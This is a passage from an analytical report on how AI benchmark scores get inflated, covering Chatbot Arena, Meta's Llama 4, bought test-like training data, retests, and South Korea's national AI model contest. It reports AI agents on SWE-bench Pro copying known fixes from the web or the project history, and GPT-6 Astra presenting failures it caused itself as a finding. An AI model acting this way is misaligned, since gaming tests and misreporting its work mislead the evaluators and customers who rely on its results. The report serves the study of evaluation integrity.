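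In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues removed one halfway through, just as the type of question was changing. That model and one other ended up too low in the ranking, and the remaining two too high. In another simulation, the ranking became unreliable when too few battles connected different groups of models. They chose the models' strengths in both simulations, so the results show how removals could distort a ranking but not how much they distorted the real leaderboard.

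### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of the models, Maverick, debuted in second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, which it described as "optimized for conversationality".

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, says Meta tuned the version on the leaderboard specifically to win votes. When asked the time, that version gave a long reply with bullet points, bold text and emojis that avoided the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, about the rate expected if visitors had voted at random. Surge AI's own judgements are not a neutral standard, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly. Even so, the reply about the time helps explain how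 a model could please visitors to the site but disappoint the people who downloaded it.

Meta entered one model on the leaderboard and released another, much as a Soviet factory might have shown the inspector a carefully finished tractor and delivered a different model to the farms. Meta had disclosed that the leaderboard version was special, so this was not false reporting, but customers could learn little from the ranking about the model they could use.

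Outside testers also had trouble reproducing Meta's results on other benchmarks. According to the Particle.news summary *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed this to differences between the cloud services running the model. A mistake in setting up a new model may lower its score, but differences between services don't explain why the model on the leaderboard differed from the released one.

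In January 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company. He said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

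Publishing the best scores from several variants under one name can produce a set of scores that no single model achieves. Suppose one variant scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in programming, and another scores 75 and 88. If the developer publishes 90 and 88, both scores are real, but customers can't get a model that achieves both. The gap between the published scores and those of any actual model can grow as the developer adds benchmarks and variants.

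LeCun's remark is the most direct statement by a senior insider, but he may not have seen the testing himself and, like many of the Soviet emigrants, may have been repeating what colleagues told him. According to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he was chief scientist of Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, which was separate from the product group behind Llama 4. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he was also highly critical of Meta's AI operation in the same interview. But his remark fits what was already known about Maverick. He did not say which benchmarks were involved or how much the scores rose.

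### Selling practice questions

Developers can also buy training data that resembles a test. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in November 2026, describes firms that create a benchmark and then sell training material for it. It compares them to cram schools for academic olympiads.

According to this account, a data firm first announces a new benchmark that almost all the leading models fail, while a partner's model does remarkably well. Developers with low scores worry about what investors and their managers will think. The firm can then offer them "sprint packs", which contain training examples from the same source as the test or reworded versions of its questions. Reworded questions are harder to detect than copied ones because searching the training data for identical text would miss them.

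Firms that sell data gain from a benchmark that models fail, whether or not the failures mean anything. Huxiu reports several ways to push scores down. Some automatic checkers reject correct solutions that don't use one particular method. Some questions are deliberately ambiguous, and some tasks combine several unrelated jobs to make a mistake more likely. A model that completes each of five jobs 80 per cent of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time. Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on the later stages of model training and whose blog Huxiu cites, writes that these firms naturally want low scores, since otherwise nobody would buy their data.

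Most of Huxiu's other sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't name any developer that bought a sprint pack or report how much a pack raised a score. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published earlier that month, also mentions firms selling questions to raise rankings, but only as something people in the industry say. The later article takes much of its information about the data business from the earlier one, so the two are not fully independent. Like Berliner's interviews with Soviet emigrants, they are best read as evidence of how people could game the system, not of how often they did.

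Huxiu reports that a single record of how a user carried out a task costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so 10,000 records cost 10 to 30 million yuan. It also reports that 10,000 to 100,000 very good examples can visibly raise a model's scores in one field within weeks. A developer that is behind on a prominent benchmark may therefore find buying such data quicker and less risky than training a new model from scratch.

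Contractors in this market also game developers' quality checks. In one order that Huxiu describes, a developer in Beijing budgeted 50 yuan each for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. After several layers of subcontractors took their shares, the students who wrote them got 1.50 to 3 yuan for each one. Buyers usually checked only 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so the contractors prepared the first 5 per cent carefully and generated the rest by script. Checking a random sample from the whole delivery would make this trick much harder.

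Some developers now test a supplier's data by training one version of a model with the data and another without, and they blacklist suppliers whose data don't help. This is a stronger check than reading a few examples. But data that imitate a benchmark will pass easily if the developer judges the result by that benchmark. The developer would need a different test to find out whether the data taught the model anything more general.

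Yunzhong He leads research on evaluation and later-stage training at Scale AI, which sells training data and helped create a prominent benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. In an interview in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, he says that the data that improve an ability are often closely related to how a benchmark measures it, and that mass-producing data very similar to a benchmark may amount to "bench-maxxing", or training for the score. He thinks developers have to find a balance, but doesn't say how similar is too similar.

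Yiyou Sun, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on a benchmark of professional tasks, is less worried about it in the same interview. He argues that models improved so quickly at programming partly because developers had many programming benchmarks to compete on, and that chasing a score does no harm if the tasks are worth doing. This is the exception in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where work on the measured task also helps with the others. The exception applies more to a benchmark of varied, realistic jobs than to one whose makers chose questions to make models fail.

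## Retests of AI benchmark scores

Optimizing for a benchmark score does little harm if the model also gets better at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Researchers can check this by measuring the same ability again with new questions, another format or real tasks. Soviet planners rarely had this option, but researchers can retest an AI model within hours. Models often score lower on the second test, and finding out why is harder than running it.

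### New questions for old tests

The best early retests were of programs that recognize objects in photographs. Researchers had competed on the same two sets of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade, and might have come to favour methods that happened to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

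Despite the size of the drops, their pattern doesn't fit gaming. The better programs' lead grew on the new images, whereas it should have shrunk if they had got ahead by adapting to the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old test had been reused. A lower score on a retest is therefore weak evidence of gaming until we know how other models did on the same questions.

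Kaggle's competitions allow a similar comparison. Entrants can follow a public ranking during the competition, but a separate set of data, used only once, decides the final order. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little sign that entrants had adapted to the public one. That is reassuring about repeated testing, but Kaggle entrants had a good reason not to game the public ranking, since it didn't decide who won, whereas developers of language models advertise their public scores.

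Language models also have a contamination problem, because their training text may include the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match the popular benchmark GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models hardly dropped. Models that could better predict the wording of the old problems tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems.

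The leading models' results are weaker evidence of clean training data than they appear to be. A model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided can gain at most five percentage points by remembering answers, even if its training data contained every question.

Outsiders also cannot determine whether a score is inflated just by searching the training data for copies of the test, because a model can be exposed to the test in less obvious ways. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarizes research on these, which include paraphrased questions, datasets derived from a benchmark and training examples that closely resemble test items. Developers can also learn about a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly and tracking the score.

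### Looking up the answer during the test

Some models now find the answers while taking the test. SWE-bench Pro gives an AI agent a real bug from a public software project and runs tests to check the agent's repair. The project's programmers fixed the bug long ago, so an agent with internet access may be able to find their solution.

Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, measured how often this happened by having an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without telling it which had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the auditor judged the agent to have retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. The agent usually found the fix on the public web. In 9 per cent of attempts, it searched the project history supplied with the task, which included the later change that fixed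 the bug.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

Much of the copying seems to have been unnecessary. In the usual set-up, Opus 4.8 solved about 87 of every 100 bugs. If it looked up 63 per cent of those fixes, it copied about 55 and worked out about 32. With lookups blocked it still solved 73, so it could apparently have worked out some 41 of the 55 by itself. Copying therefore raised the score by at most 14 points, and possibly by less, since the restrictions also cut the agent off from documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult.

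Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test. The ranks below are out of the 18 results Jain lists, some of which are for the same model at different effort settings.

| Model | Usual score | Restricted score | Usual rank | Restricted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 | 13 |
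| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 leads the older Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the usual set-up but by only six in the restricted one. Opus 4.6's score hardly depended on web access, so the usual scores exaggerate how much its successor improved. The ImageNet retest left the order of the programs largely intact, but this one moved Composer from the middle of the list to the bottom.

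Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it runs a private benchmark based on unpublished code and doubts about public tests make that benchmark more attractive. But it also reported that its own model, Composer, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and said it no longer treats the model's usual score there as reliable. The size of the gaps also depends on the instructions, because agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later history from the tasks.

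Others have found the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety hid the project history and blocked the main addresses of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that agents may find other routes to existing fixes. Vaughan (2026) reports in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that the model GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower when the test included measures against copying. He adds that copying a fix takes far less computing than working one out, so the benchmark also makes models that copy look cheaper to run than they are.

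The model's own conduct inflated the score, which has no Soviet counterpart because a tractor can't improve its own inspection result. None of this shows that a developer told its model to cheat, but the inflated score misleads customers either way.

### Practice for the type of question

A model can also score well on a benchmark because it was trained on the same kind of question, even if it never saw the actual questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as misconduct. For example, a developer may include question-and-answer exercises in the training data, or choose between two text sources by checking which gives better benchmark scores.

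To measure the effect, they took 56 models and compared those that developers had trained before November 2023 with later ones. From about that date, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Larger models and longer training also raise scores, so the comparison had to allow for computing power. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing used to train it, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 19 on GSM8K.

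The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' estimated advantage became too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the advantage had come mostly from earlier training on similar questions.

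Models that had used more computing still scored higher after the practice, so it had not hidden all the real differences between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the suspected effect deliberately by giving some copies of the older models practice. These copies gained a lead like that of the newer models. The lead disappeared when the researchers gave all the models further practice.

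Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, to separate practice from memorization. Evaluators usually give the model a question from these benchmarks without listing the options, then check which of several answers it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but a large lead appeared when the same questions were turned into multiple choice. Memorized questions would not easily explain a lead that depends on the format. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the list of options was removed. These results suggest that the newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more.

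The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may have become better at mathematics. After equal preparation, the newer models had no remaining advantage on this test, but this does not show that their earlier training was worthless.

When all models were given equal preparation, their ranks changed by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places. The apparent progress since November 2023 in what models could do with a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

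Developers can take this kind of preparation much further. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains the model on the highest-scoring ones. Even those documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied test items would have found few.

### Giving every model the same preparation

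Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid practice for the test. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners from high-altitude countries had an advantage at those Games, and the organizers never banned altitude training. They propose preparing every model equally before comparing the results.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better 24 per cent of the time before equal preparation and 12 per cent after, on average.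 Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

So much of the disagreement among benchmarks seems to come from uneven preparation rather than from models having different strengths. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The method also needs many suitable training questions, so Zhang and colleagues had to leave out benchmarks with fewer than 1,000. It measures what a model could do after further training, which matters to a company that plans to adapt the model but not to a customer who will use it as it is.

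The choice of practice material can also affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set. They developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer, from which the model learns the format. The model then answers the benchmark's other questions many times, and training rewards it for giving its most common answer to each, whether or not that answer is correct.

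Wang and Heckel retested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it that other teams had trained further to reason better. In published results, those versions scored on average 27 points higher than the original. When all the models were given the same preparation before the test, the lead almost vanished. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage, so giving models the same preparation doesn't erase every improvement.

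Some of the 27 points may come from differences in how the teams ran their tests, since Wang and Heckel took those scores from the teams' papers. The original model's training data might also have included some of the questions, in which case the extra practice could have helped it recall the answers. Wang and Heckel checked that a model prepared on one half of a test did equally well on the other half. This rules out that models had merely adapted to the practice questions, but it wouldn't reveal whether questions from both halves were already in the original training data.

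Lack of practice can make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel found that some models scored poorly at first on a medical diagnosis test that had no training set, but came close to human doctors after preparation. A low score on an unfamiliar benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's other scores are inflated.

Equal preparation might also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves mathematically that current benchmarks leave developers without a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the evaluator tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. However, an evaluator can only tune models whose developers provide the necessary access, and the top-ranked companies generally keep their models' parameters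 secret.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Even a clean, fair score may be a poor measure of a model's usefulness if the benchmark covers too little of the job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered 11 tasks and six models. The graders applied the standards Epoch expects of its employees.

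In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models.

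Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside four other models. None of the six met the employee standard either, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

A model that leads the index can still fall short on the work test, even if its developer did not train it for benchmarks. The index compares models with one another, while the work test compares them with what Epoch expects of people, so even the best available model can fall short. A small difference between two models on the work test also means little, because the test has only 11 tasks. A single task that one model completes perfectly and the other fails entirely moves the average gap by nine points. The index also hides differences unrelated to gaming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on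 math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier pair overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. In software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Another test of professional work, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in fields including chip design, finance and law. Kan and colleagues thought the model was bad at software engineering, however, so buyers would do best to look at results for work close to their own.

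Models that score well on benchmarks can do far worse on freelance work. Human judges for the Remote Labor Index compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. In Cursor's restricted runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fixed roughly three-quarters or more of the bugs on SWE-bench Multilingual. This contrast isn't evidence that the programming scores were false, because there is no reason to expect a test of bug fixing to predict how well a model can animate a video.

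Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* points out that SWE-bench and similar tests check only whether code works, not its quality. It cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores often wrote fixes that a project's maintainers would not have accepted. Cognition was introducing a rival benchmark, so it had a reason to stress these faults. Still, the Soviet glassworks had the same problem, because their target counted square metres of glass and ignored how easily it broke.

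*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks based on work, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that their tasks were still too self-contained to show whether AI could take over a whole job. Hong and colleagues name training for the test as only one of several reasons why scores overstate usefulness. Benchmark makers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and to set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than what people can do.

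### Finding the cause

A retest is most useful if it can separate the possible causes of a high score. For each cause, the table shows whether a model that leads on a benchmark for that reason alone should keep its lead when researchers repeat the test in different ways.

| Reason for the lead | Same test again | New questions, same format | Same ability, new format | Broader work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
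| Selective disclosure of a lucky run | No | No | No | No |
| Contamination | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
| Practice for the type of question | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Real skill, but a narrow test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

Suppose a developer reports a score of 80. Several reruns of the same test average 78, new questions of the same kind lower the score to 74, and a different format lowers it to 68. The simplest explanation is that two points came from luck, four from memorized questions and six from practice with the format, though the new questions might just be harder, as they were for ImageNet. If models that could not have seen the original test also lose three points on the new questions, memorization can explain only one of the four points.

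In real cases, these causes usually overlap. A company that bought thousands of reworded test questions would have both contaminated its training data and given its model practice. During the test, an agent can also look up the fix for any bug that has a public solution. Cursor's restricted runs exposed such lookups, which new questions from equally old projects would not have done.

A rerun can also fail to reveal selective disclosure. If a developer tests many variants privately, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the winner may keep its lead in a rerun because it is better than the others. If a developer publishes only its ten best scores from fifty benchmarks, rerunning those ten benchmarks will confirm the scores. To detect the selection, outsiders would have to run the other forty or see a record of every test the developer carried out.

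None of these designs can establish intent. Two developers' models could show identical drops in score on new questions even if one developer bought the answers and the other copied a website without noticing that it contained the test. Developers often prepare models for the type of question deliberately, but they may describe this openly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite the technical report for StableLM 2, whose developers rewrote some of their training data to look more like question answering. They chose to do this, but that is hardly evidence that they wanted to deceive anyone.

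To establish intent, investigators would need the kinds of evidence that exposed the Soviet frauds, such as internal records and accounts from people who took part. A developer may honestly believe its score before a retest. But once it learns from the retest that most of its lead disappears on new questions or without web access, it can no longer advertise the old score in good faith.

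## State-set AI targets in South Korea and China

Benchmark scores usually matter because customers and investors see them. In South Korea, scores have also helped decide which developers receive public support, through a government contest with unusually well-documented results. China's government has set national targets for the spread of AI in a guideline that does not explain how to measure that spread.

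### A target of 95 per cent

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other companies can build on. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted Korean language models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones. The ministry chose five teams and planned to reduce their number in rounds.

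Each team that survives a round receives computing power. Officials valued the processors for the second half of 2026 at about 40 billion won per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). Four teams were competing for three places, so the third-placed team would get as much as the winner, while the fourth would get none of the processors. Soviet bonuses similarly jumped once 100 per cent of the plan was reached.

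The 95 per cent target is less exact than it looks, because whether a model meets it depends on the test. If the best model in the world scores 98 on an easy test, a Korean model with 94 meets the target, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. If the two models score 60 and 50 on a harder test, the Korean model falls well short.

The target also rises whenever a foreign developer releases a better model. This differs from a ratchet because a Korean team's own success doesn't make its later target harder, so the team has no reason to hold back. But the team can improve a great deal and still end up further from the target than when it started.

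### What counts as independent

The ministry also wanted the models to be independent, and the first round led to a dispute over what that meant. Naver Cloud, one of the five teams, had used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. A vision encoder converts images into a form a language model can work with. Naver argued that it had developed the core of the model itself. Upstage, a start-up, was accused of basing its model on one from the Chinese developer Zhipu. It opened its training records to inspection, and its accuser apologized.

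In January 2026 the ministry ruled that teams could use published designs but had to train their own weights, the numbers a model learns from data. It eliminated Naver Cloud for keeping the encoder's existing weights, although the team's scores were high enough to go through. It eliminated a second team, NC AI, because of its scores.

Naver and its critics largely agreed on what the model contained and disagreed mainly about whether the encoder broke the rules. The requirement was vague enough to cause a dispute even if nobody lied. No benchmark could have settled it, because a borrowed component may score as well as an original one, or better.

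The elimination of two teams left a vacancy, which the ministry filled through an extra selection won by Motif Technologies, another start-up. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that people criticized the ministry for changing its original rules.

### How a 16-point lead became four

In the second round, teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. Of the benchmark points, 25 were for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private company compiles from nine tests, and 15 were for a test run by the National Information Society Agency, a state body.

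Lee reports the index scores below. The other figures come from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Index score (of 100) | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

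Motif's model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The ministry eliminated it on 18 August 2026.

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the state's scoring. The index runs to 100 but was worth 25 points, so the ministry seems to have divided each score by four. 유 (2026) reports in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* that Motif's unrounded score was 47.4. A quarter of that is 11.85, which rounds to the 11.9 the ministry awarded.

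The teams scored similarly on the state's own test, from 12.7 points out of 15 for Motif to 13.4 for SK Telecom. Because these gaps were small, Motif still led LG by 4.0 points across all the benchmarks. But LG scored 2.4 points more than Motif in the experts' ratings and 4.8 more in the users' ratings, and finished 3.2 points ahead overall.

A test's official weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Dividing the index score by four is a neutral way to convert it, but no team reached 50 on the index, so none could earn even half of the 25 points. A part of the evaluation on which all teams do about equally well also decides very little, however many points it carries. The experts' ratings carried nearly 50% more weight than the users', but the gap between the best and worst team was only 2.4 points in the experts' ratings, compared with 5.0 in the users'.

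The ministry could also have given the top model on the index all 25 points and the others points in proportion to their scores. Based on the published figures, Motif would then have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with about 77.6, so LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. But if the ministry had scaled every part of the evaluation this way, Motif would again have come last, by roughly half a point.

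So an apparently technical choice could have decided which company received computing worth 40 billion won. This gives teams a reason to bargain over the formula before a round begins, as Soviet managers bargained over their targets. The ministry said it had consulted the teams several times and that none had objected when it sent them the final rules.

### Experts and users

Some of the remaining 60 points were for things harder to measure than benchmark performance. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) describes a panel of ten outside experts who gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the project's wider effects and the team's plans to contribute. They also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. After the first round, the ministry raised the weight of usability in the experts' ratings from 10 points to 15.

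A team can promise more than it will deliver, and experts can't test a plan the way they can test a model. Even so, the experts' average ratings of the four teams were close. Outsiders would need the individual ratings to tell whether the experts agreed with one another.

The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups, who awarded up to 15 points, and 185 members of the public, who awarded up to 10. The ministry had drawn 200 members of the public at random from about 1,400 applicants, with quotas for age and sex, but some had conflicts of interest and others never submitted ratings. It also looked for people who had given one company full marks or the lowest possible marks.

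Officials said the public's ratings had not affected who was eliminated. The published scores support this, since Motif would have been at least a point behind LG without those ratings.

A more serious weakness is that users knew which company had made each model, according to *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026), a report on plans to hide the names in the third round. LG and SK Telecom are household names in South Korea, so Motif had good reason to ask whether familiarity had influenced the ratings. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Upstage is also a start-up and came within a point of both large companies.

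### Did Motif train for the index?

Five days before the result, a ministry official said the evaluators were examining whether a model was good in general or over-optimized for particular tests. iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026) quotes the remark in a report on Motif's surprising lead. LG, now last on the index, had led the first round's benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40. The two rounds used different tests, so LG's drop in rank doesn't mean its model had become worse.

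Suspicion centred on AfterQuery, an American company that finds weaknesses in a model's benchmark results and sells data and training methods to correct them. It had approached teams in the project around the time of a machine-learning conference in South Korea in July 2026. It later announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. iNews24's *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* (2026) reports that two of the four were in the current index and a third had been in an earlier version.

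Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied that the company had bought data for agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. He argued that a useful model has to do many such tasks, and that its benchmark scores naturally rise if it gets better at them. The case he describes is the exception that Holmström and Milgrom's theory allows for.

*이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports that staff at rival companies, speaking anonymously, were not satisfied and said Motif should publish its scores from before and after it worked with AfterQuery. That would show how much the data had raised the scores, but only a comparison on other agent tasks could show whether the model had also become more useful.

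The size of Motif's lead is some evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. Motif was ten points ahead of Upstage. If the index weighted all nine tests equally, a gain of 20 points on each of the two current tests that AfterQuery advertised would raise the total by about 4.4 points. Motif would have needed an extra 45 points on each for those two tests alone to account for the lead. The real weights may differ, though, and the same data could have helped on several other tests in the index.

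Motif's last place on the state test doesn't show that its index score overstated its ability either. Motif was only 0.7 points behind the leader. The test covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions, but not agent tasks, where AfterQuery's data should have helped most. The ministry praised Motif's results in agent tasks and programming as close to those of the leading global companies, as 안 (2026) reported in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*.

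### What the index's operator could check

In an email quoted by 김 (2026) in *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"*, Artificial Analysis called using benchmarks to find and correct a model's weaknesses a normal part of development, but warned against optimizing so heavily for one test that only the score improves. It said that it reviews models' answers, reasoning and activity logs for signs of this, looks for unusual score patterns, uses some tests of its own and regularly changes the index. It did not disclose whether it had ever found a case, or whether it would then remove the score, retest the model or warn the public.

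At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis looked into the accusations and reported that it had found no proof of systematic memorization or overfitting (fitting a model so closely to particular examples that it does worse on new ones). Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung therefore said at the 18 August briefing that the issue had played no part in the scoring.

This answer does not rule out that Motif trained its model on tasks similar to those in the benchmark. A person in the industry told 서 (2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*) that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's output when it is queried. Memorized answers might leave traces in that output. But a model that has practised thousands of similar banking tasks will work through a new one normally, and its logs will look like those of a model that is simply good at banking tasks.

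Only Motif and AfterQuery could say what data the model learned from. The ministry was paying for the contest and could have made access to training records a condition of entry. A similar check had cleared up the accusation against Upstage in the first round. It would be harder here, because investigators would have to judge how similar the training tasks were to the tests, and the companies might regard the data as a trade secret.

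The public evidence gives reason to suspect that Motif prepared its model for the test, though Motif denies doing so. The evidence shows no sign that Motif reported a score it had not achieved.

### Motif's objection

Motif first accepted its elimination, but nine days later, on 27 August, it formally objected and asked for the detailed scores, the experts' criteria and an explanation of why the experts' conclusions differed so much from the results of a global benchmark. It said it didn't want to overturn the result and would not take part in the third round in any case.

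On 18 August the ministry released only the average scores and the gap between the best and worst team in each part. Two days later it named the top team in each category. It published every team's scores on the day of Motif's objection, after the other teams had agreed.

Motif then questioned how the ministry had chosen the experts and what standards they had applied. One rival said that Motif kept changing its complaint and that the experts could not be named, because South Korea has few qualified people and any who were identified could not serve again. Another rival thought Motif had a point. The ministry had released only the experts' total for each team, so outsiders could not see how they had reached it.

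The ministry dismissed the objection on 10 September. Its letter reportedly gave no reasons, and officials promised to explain the decision to Motif separately (ZDNet Korea, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*, 2026). They had said beforehand that they would look mainly for procedural faults. The dismissal therefore indicates that the ministry thought it had followed its own rules, but not whether those rules selected the three most useful models.

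### Changing the rules for the third round

Even before the objection, the ministry was considering new criteria. People at two of the surviving companies said that the balance between benchmarks, experts and users could change. One of them argued for giving benchmarks less weight, because developers can raise even a fairly small model's score by concentrating on a particular test. All three survivors had done worse than Motif on the index and stood to gain from such a change, though the argument may well be right. A person at one of the companies in the project warned that reducing the weight of benchmarks would give more weight to the experts' opaque ratings.

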